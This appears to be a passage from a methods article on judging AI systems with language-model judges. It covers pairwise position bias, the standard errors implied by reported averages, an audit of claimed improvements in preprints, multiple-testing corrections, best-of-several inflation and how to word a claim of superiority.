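Pairwise judging may be the most effective of these changes. Anand compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items. Four judges chose the better response in each pair twice, once in each order. They agreed much more closely on which systems were better than they did when giving scores. The reliability limit for one judge rose to 0.986, compared with 0.600 to 0.792 for scores from the nine-judge panel. It was still between 0.954 and 0.974 after Anand removed the oldest models. These estimates come from few systems, but the lowest value in their 95% intervals, 0.824, was above the 0.798 that MT-Bench reached with its own scoring method.

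Pairwise judging introduces a bias toward the response that comes first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. If one of two equally good systems always came first, it would win about 54% of the time.

Rerunning the judge with the pair in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found two that were highly consistent across reruns but strongly biased by position. The remedy is to show every pair in both orders. If the verdict changes, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends recording a tie or asking a person. Judging both orders takes two calls per item, the same as scoring A and B separately.

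The order in which a judge sees two texts matters most when the texts are close in quality. Brocai and Becker had six models compare school texts and student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs furthest apart in quality, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. They argue that verdicts that change with the order do little harm when ranking many texts of varied quality. But two systems a few tenths of a point apart will produce many close pairs, so a tester should expect many ties.

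In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) also compared the two methods. They had Qwen3-14B score creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5, and also choose the better of two pieces. They estimated that ranking by scores was 4.5 times as noisy as direct comparison (35.65 against 7.85).

That ratio is weak evidence about judges in general. The model's scores rose by only 0.028 points for each point in the experts' ratings, and dividing by such a small number makes the noise estimate very large. The model was also poor at direct comparison, choosing the better piece only 55% to 64% of the time. Pairwise judging would probably have a much smaller advantage with a judge whose scores track quality reasonably well.

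A pairwise result shows how often A wins but not by how much, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* warns that verdicts can look decisive even when the average scores are almost the same. The win rate may be enough for a developer who only has to choose between A and B.

Ten items are also too few for pairwise judging. In Anand's study, two systems' win rates against the baseline had to differ by 19.1 percentage points to be distinguishable with 30 items and one judge, and by about 10 points with 500 items. If the judge compares A and B directly on ten items with no ties, A has to win at least nine for a significant result on the sign test. If A's true win rate is 65%, that happens about 9% of the time. Card and colleagues use the same rate in an example with human preferences, where power is about 30% with 25 people and more than 80% with 100.

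## Reading and reporting a claim of superiority

Published comparisons often give only two averages and the number of items. These figures put limits on the standard error, and sometimes the limits alone show that a gap can't be significant.

### What two averages reveal

Suppose a paper reports that A averaged 4.4 and B 4.1 on ten items, with whole-number scores from 1 to 5. Scores vary least when they all lie next to their average. For A that means six 4s and four 5s, and for B nine 4s and one 5. In general:

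smallest standard error of an average = √(*f* × (1 − *f*) / (*n* − 1))

Here *f* is the fractional part of the average, 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. The standard errors are at least 0.163 and 0.100, so the unpaired standard error of the gap is at least 0.19. With the multiplier of 2.101 for two lists of ten scores, the gap would have to be at least 0.40 to be significant. Pairing could lower the standard error to 0.153, but a gap of 0.3 on ten pairs of whole-number scores can't be significant even then.

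The scores could also vary much more. A's 4.4 could come from eight 5s, a 3 and a 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 instead of 0.52. B's 4.1 could come from seven 5s, a 4 and two 1s. The unpaired standard error would then be 0.68, so a reader who has only the two averages can tell only that it is between 0.19 and 0.68.

The lower limit is no help when an average is a whole number, because all ten scores could be the same. It also fails if the judge can give fractional scores, as in *Structure-Guided Memory Consolidation for Mitigating Compounding Errors in Literature Review Generation* (2025), which keeps scores such as 4.5. Ten whole-number scores produce an average with at most one decimal place, so an average of 4.72 on ten items means that the authors averaged several scores per item or allowed fractions.

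A reader can also turn the significance test around and ask how steady the differences would have to be:

largest standard deviation of the differences = gap × √*n* / multiplier

With ten items, a gap is significant on the t test only if the standard deviation of the paired differences is less than about 1.4 times the gap. For a gap of 0.3, that limit is 0.42. The standard deviation in the running example is 0.675.

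If a paper gives a margin of error, the reader should check what it covers. Messing found that several benchmarks of AI agents report only the variation between repeated runs on the same tasks, which leaves out variation from the choice of tasks. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals did not overlap for four of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing also accounted for variation from the choice of tasks and the software that runs the agents, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

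### What to ask the authors

The most useful thing to request is each system's score on each item. For two systems and ten items, that is twenty numbers, which rarely reveal anything confidential. With them, a reader can compute the paired standard error, run any of the usual tests and see whether one item produced most of the gap. If the authors will share only one number, the best one to request is the standard deviation of the paired differences.

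A table of results can't show how many systems, judge prompts or sets of items the authors tested before choosing which ones to report.

The reader should also ask for the outputs, the rubric and the judge's exact version. Scoring twenty outputs with a second judge costs a few dollars, so anyone with the outputs can check whether the gap depends on the judge.

### How published improvements compare with the noise

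Anand audited preprints from 2024 to 2026 to see how large their claimed improvements were and how much they disclosed. Five search queries, fixed in advance, returned 628 preprints, from which Anand drew 320 at random. A language model coded them, and it had to quote its evidence or state that the paper didn't report the information. It successfully coded 312, of which 227 compared systems using a model as judge. A person also coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with 88% of them.

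The papers yielded 157 usable improvements. Anand could convert 60 of them to a 0-to-5 scale. Another 53 were win rates, and 44 used scales that Anand could not convert. The median of the 60 was 0.28 points (0.22 on a 1-to-5 scale), and the middle half ran from 0.13 to 0.63.

Seventeen of the 60 gaps were on MT-Bench, for which Anand had measured the MDD, the smallest observed gap distinguishable from zero. The median of the seventeen was 0.17 points, and all of them were below the MDD, which is 0.63 with 30 items and 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80. Nine of the papers stated how many items they used, and their gaps were also below the MDD for those numbers of items.

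Of all 60 improvements, 60% to 73% fell below the MDD, depending on whether Anand used the MDD for AlpacaEval 2 or Arena-Hard. Anand treats this range as an upper bound for three reasons. Most of the papers used their own tests, whose MDDs nobody has measured. Some used more items than the 30 in Anand's standard comparison. Anand's general rubric also separates systems less well than a benchmark's own scoring method, at least on MT-Bench.

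The MDD allows for judges' preferences, which Anand estimated from 42 quite different systems. Many papers instead compare a model with a modified version of itself, and judges may disagree less about two such similar systems. An improvement below the MDD may also be statistically significant under the one judge the paper used. The audit therefore shows that most of the improvements are too small to assume that another judge would confirm them, not that they are false.

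Disclosure was patchy:

| What the paper discloses | Share of 227 papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91.2% |
| Number of items | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 45.8% |
| Exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |
| Control of presentation order | 15.9% |

The figure for the judge's version is the least certain, because the human coder used a looser standard than the model for what counts as an exact version. Only 64.3% of the papers gave both the judge's name and the number of items, which are both needed to estimate an MDD.

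Anand also found that improvements exceeded the MDD more often in papers that gave both details (14 of 35, or 40%) than in papers that didn't (6 of 25, or 24%). But chance could easily produce a difference this large (*p* is about 0.2).

### Two comparisons on ten topics

Research on automatic literature surveys often uses designs similar to the running example. A system writes a survey article on each of ten or twenty topics, and one or more models score the articles from 1 to 5.

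Wu, Chia and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSurvey2*, compared their system with an earlier one, AutoSurvey, on ten topics and concluded that theirs "consistently outperforms" existing systems. The paper gives average scores for coverage, structure and relevance but no standard errors or scores by topic. It lists overall averages of 4.76 for AutoSurvey2 and 4.60 for AutoSurvey, but AutoSurvey's three scores average 4.65, so the gap is 0.11 instead of 0.16.

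Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightRAG*, also used ten topics. Their system scored 3.60 for the quality of its outlines, and the best competing system, SurveyGen, scored 3.42. The table shows how steady the paired differences would have to be for each gap to be significant on the t test, assuming that the systems wrote on the same topics:

| Comparison | Gap | Largest standard deviation for significance |
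|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey2 − AutoSurvey, coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| AutoSurvey2 − AutoSurvey, structure | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| AutoSurvey2 − AutoSurvey, relevance | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| AutoSurvey2 − AutoSurvey, average of the three | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| AutoSurvey2 with − without its planner, structure | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| InsightRAG − SurveyGen, outline quality | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The relevance gap adds up to 0.2 of a point over all ten topics. Averaging three criteria would reduce the running example's standard deviation from 0.675 to 0.39 at best. That is still more than twice the 0.15 that the overall gap requires. The scores in *AutoSurvey2* may vary less, since they are close to the maximum and Wu and colleagues averaged an unstated number of assessors. Even so, the averages don't support the word "consistently", which describes individual topics.

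The evidence for the planner, the component that outlines the article, is much stronger. Without it, the structure score fell from 4.68 to 3.78, and a drop that large would be significant unless it varied greatly between topics. According to the paper, AutoSurvey2 without its planner still beats earlier systems, but that version's overall average is 4.35, lower than the 4.60 reported for the earlier system AutoSurvey.

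For the finished articles, Lin and colleagues used three judge models from different companies. Each system received 30 scores, but there were still only ten paired differences to test. Experts compared articles on two of the topics and preferred InsightRAG's in all six comparisons. Six wins out of six would give *p* = 0.031 on a sign test if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because they cover only two topics.

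The paper's largest differences are in citations, not in ratings that differ by a few tenths of a point. InsightRAG's citations fully supported 86% of its claims, compared with 48% for the next best system. It also found 41% of the references in human-written surveys, while no competitor found more than 11%. Ten topics may well be enough to establish differences this large.

Using more topics and judges helps, but a small gap can still be inconclusive. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) used 20 topics and three judge models. With 20 topics, an overall gap of 0.11 is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-topic differences is below 0.24.

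### When the winner is the best of several

The standard error of a gap applies only if the tester chose A and B before seeing the scores. If the tester picked A because it scored highest among several candidates, part of its lead is probably luck.

Suppose five identical systems are each scored on ten items, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.55. Each average then has a standard error of 0.174. If the systems' scores are independent, the expected gap between the highest and lowest averages is about 0.40, larger than the gap in the running example. If some items are harder for all five systems, giving their scores the running example's correlation of 0.23, the expected gap is still about 0.35.

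The highest of the five averages will be about 0.20 above the systems' true average. A developer who tries five versions of a prompt and reports the best one should therefore expect a lower score on new items. Messing gives a general formula for this inflation:

expected inflation = expected maximum of *K* standard normal values × standard deviation of the noise

The first factor is 1.16 for five versions and about 2.0 for 27. Messing uses 27 because Meta reportedly tested that many private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result. In a simulation based on Arena data, choosing the best of 27 raised a model's rating by 56 points when one judge with one prompt decided the battles. Averaging three judges and five prompt wordings reduced the gain to 32 points.

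The simplest remedy is to score the winner and its competitor again on items that weren't used to select the winner. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final result. With ten items, that leaves only two or three, so a tester who wants to try several versions needs a larger set.

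### Correcting for several tests

Testing several criteria also makes a false positive more likely. If the systems are equally good and a tester runs fifteen independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Comparing three competing systems on five criteria can require fifteen tests.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and counts a difference as significant only if its p-value is below the result. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The Holm correction gives the same protection but can detect more real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. The tester stops at the first p-value that is too large and counts only the differences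 before it as significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the expected share of false positives among the significant results. With five tests, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The tester finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. Here are invented p-values for five criteria:

| Criterion | *p* | Holm limit | Significant (Holm) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant (Benjamini-Hochberg) |
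|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| Clarity | 0.021 | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| Tone | 0.035 | 0.025 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| Brevity | 0.190 | 0.050 | No | 0.05 | No |

Only the difference in accuracy would be significant under the Bonferroni correction. Holm is the better choice when a single false claim would do damage, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for differences worth studying further.

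With ten items, either correction is very strict. For fifteen tests, the first limit is 0.0033. To get below that on the exact tests, A would have to beat B on all ten items, since nine wins and a tie give *p* = 0.0039.

Rubric criteria are usually correlated because the same judge reads the same output for each one, and a well-written answer may score higher on clarity, completeness and accuracy together. Fifteen correlated tests are less likely to produce at least one false positive than fifteen independent ones, and if they were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 5%. Holm remains valid for correlated tests but becomes stricter than necessary. Benjamini-Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation.

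Because scores on different criteria are correlated, leads on five criteria also aren't five separate pieces of evidence. If the tester mainly wants to know which system is better overall, it makes more sense to choose one main score in advance, such as the average of all criteria on each item, and test only that.

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of testing criteria separately. Pradhan and colleagues compared two systems at Bloomberg that find legal documents and write answers from them. GPT-4o judged each answer to 117 real queries ten times, and they used the majority verdict. They ran Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on six measures and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which they chose over Holm and Bonferroni because the study was exploratory.

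System B was significantly better on relevance, completeness and correctness, while System A was significantly better on readability and on avoiding one kind of hallucination, invented content. The systems did not differ significantly on another kind of hallucination. An average over all six measures would have hidden this trade-off. The adjusted p-value for completeness was about 10⁻¹⁸, but the values for relevance, readability and invented content were between 0.02 and 0.04.

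The correction accounts only for the number of tests. System B used GPT-4, a model from the judge's own family, to write its answers, and no correction of p-values can remove any preference the judge may have for that family. The paper also reports p-values without average scores, so readers can't tell whether the smaller differences matter in practice.

### Choosing a system and claiming it is better

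In the running example, the 90% probability from the flat prior is reason enough for a developer to choose A. A is still the sensible choice after accounting for the size of a possible mistake. The expected loss from choosing A is the chance that it is worse multiplied by how much worse it would be on average in that case. This is about 0.01 rating points, compared with about 0.31 for choosing B. With the sceptical prior based on typical gaps of around 0.2, the losses are roughly 0.02 for A and 0.15 for B.

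Suppose A costs more to run, and the extra cost is worthwhile only if A leads by at least 0.2. The probability of such a lead is about two in three under the flat prior and lower under the sceptical one, so the developer might reasonably keep B or collect more data. The calculation also assumes that the judge is not biased towards either system.

Claiming that system A is superior requires more evidence than choosing to use it, because readers may rely on the claim for other tasks and with other judges. Researchers can justify using A with ten scores, but they should describe that as a choice.

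The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant gap as proof of equality. To claim that two systems are equivalent, a tester should decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, say 0.2, and show that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. In the running example, the interval is −0.09 to 0.69, so it does not show equivalence. If the true gap were zero, a comparison with this much variation would need about 100 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

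Lin and colleagues describe their system's survey quality as "comparable" to that of a plain language model. The word fits two similar averages, but showing that the systems are practically equal on ten topics would require a confidence interval for the difference in mean scores that includes only differences too small to matter.

### Wording the result

The wording should match the evidence. The first example below uses the running data, and the other two are invented:

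| Evidence | Suggested wording |
|---|---|
| Ten items, one judge, interval includes zero | "A averaged 4.4 and B 4.1 on ten items (gap 0.3, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.78). This does not establish which is better. We used A because it scored higher and costs the same." |
| Sixty items, one judge, interval excludes zero | "A scored higher than B on 60 contract-drafting tasks when judged by model J (gap 0.30, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.47). We did not test other judges or collect human ratings." |
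| 150 items, five judges, lawyers' ratings on 60 random items | "A produces better contract drafts than B on tasks like these. We estimate that lawyers would rate its drafts 0.25 points higher (95% interval 0.10 to 0.40)." |

The second wording names the judge because the interval doesn't account for how the result could change with a different judge. The third can leave the judges out of the main claim because the human ratings correct for preferences the judges share, but it still applies only to tasks and raters like those in the study.

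Authors should not say that A "tends to outperform" B when the interval includes zero, because that still claims A is better. They should word the abstract as carefully as the results section, because many people read only the abstract.

### A short reporting checklist

A report of a small comparison should include:

- whether the claim is about these outputs, this judge, other judges or human readers
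- the number of items, how the authors chose them, and which ones share a source
- the number of outputs per item and judge runs per output, and how the authors combined the scores
- the judge's exact version, prompt, rubric and settings, and whether it is related to A or B
- the gap, its 95% interval and the method used to calculate it
- the scores for each item
- every system, criterion, prompt and judge the authors tried, and any correction for multiple tests
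- the results of any check against human ratings
- which of these decisions the authors made before seeing the scores

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), NIST's report AI 800-3, offers official guidance on much of this list. According to NIST's summary, evaluators should disclose the assumptions behind their analysis and say whether their result concerns a fixed set of questions or the wider population of similar ones. The usual standard error gives a valid interval for the wider population but too wide an interval for the fixed set. The report's examples are tests of accuracy, so they help little with a judge's preferences.

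A companion document, NIST AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for automated tests, including how to analyse and report results. NIST published a draft for comment in January 2026, alongside *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, gives more detailed guidance on judges. It tells evaluators to check a judge's scores against human ratings on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges and prediction-powered inference. It also recommends power analysis, reporting uncertainty, keeping complete logs of the judge's replies, and agreeing on the research plan before collecting data. But the guidance excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't cover what an evaluator may conclude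 from a gap of 0.3 on ten items.
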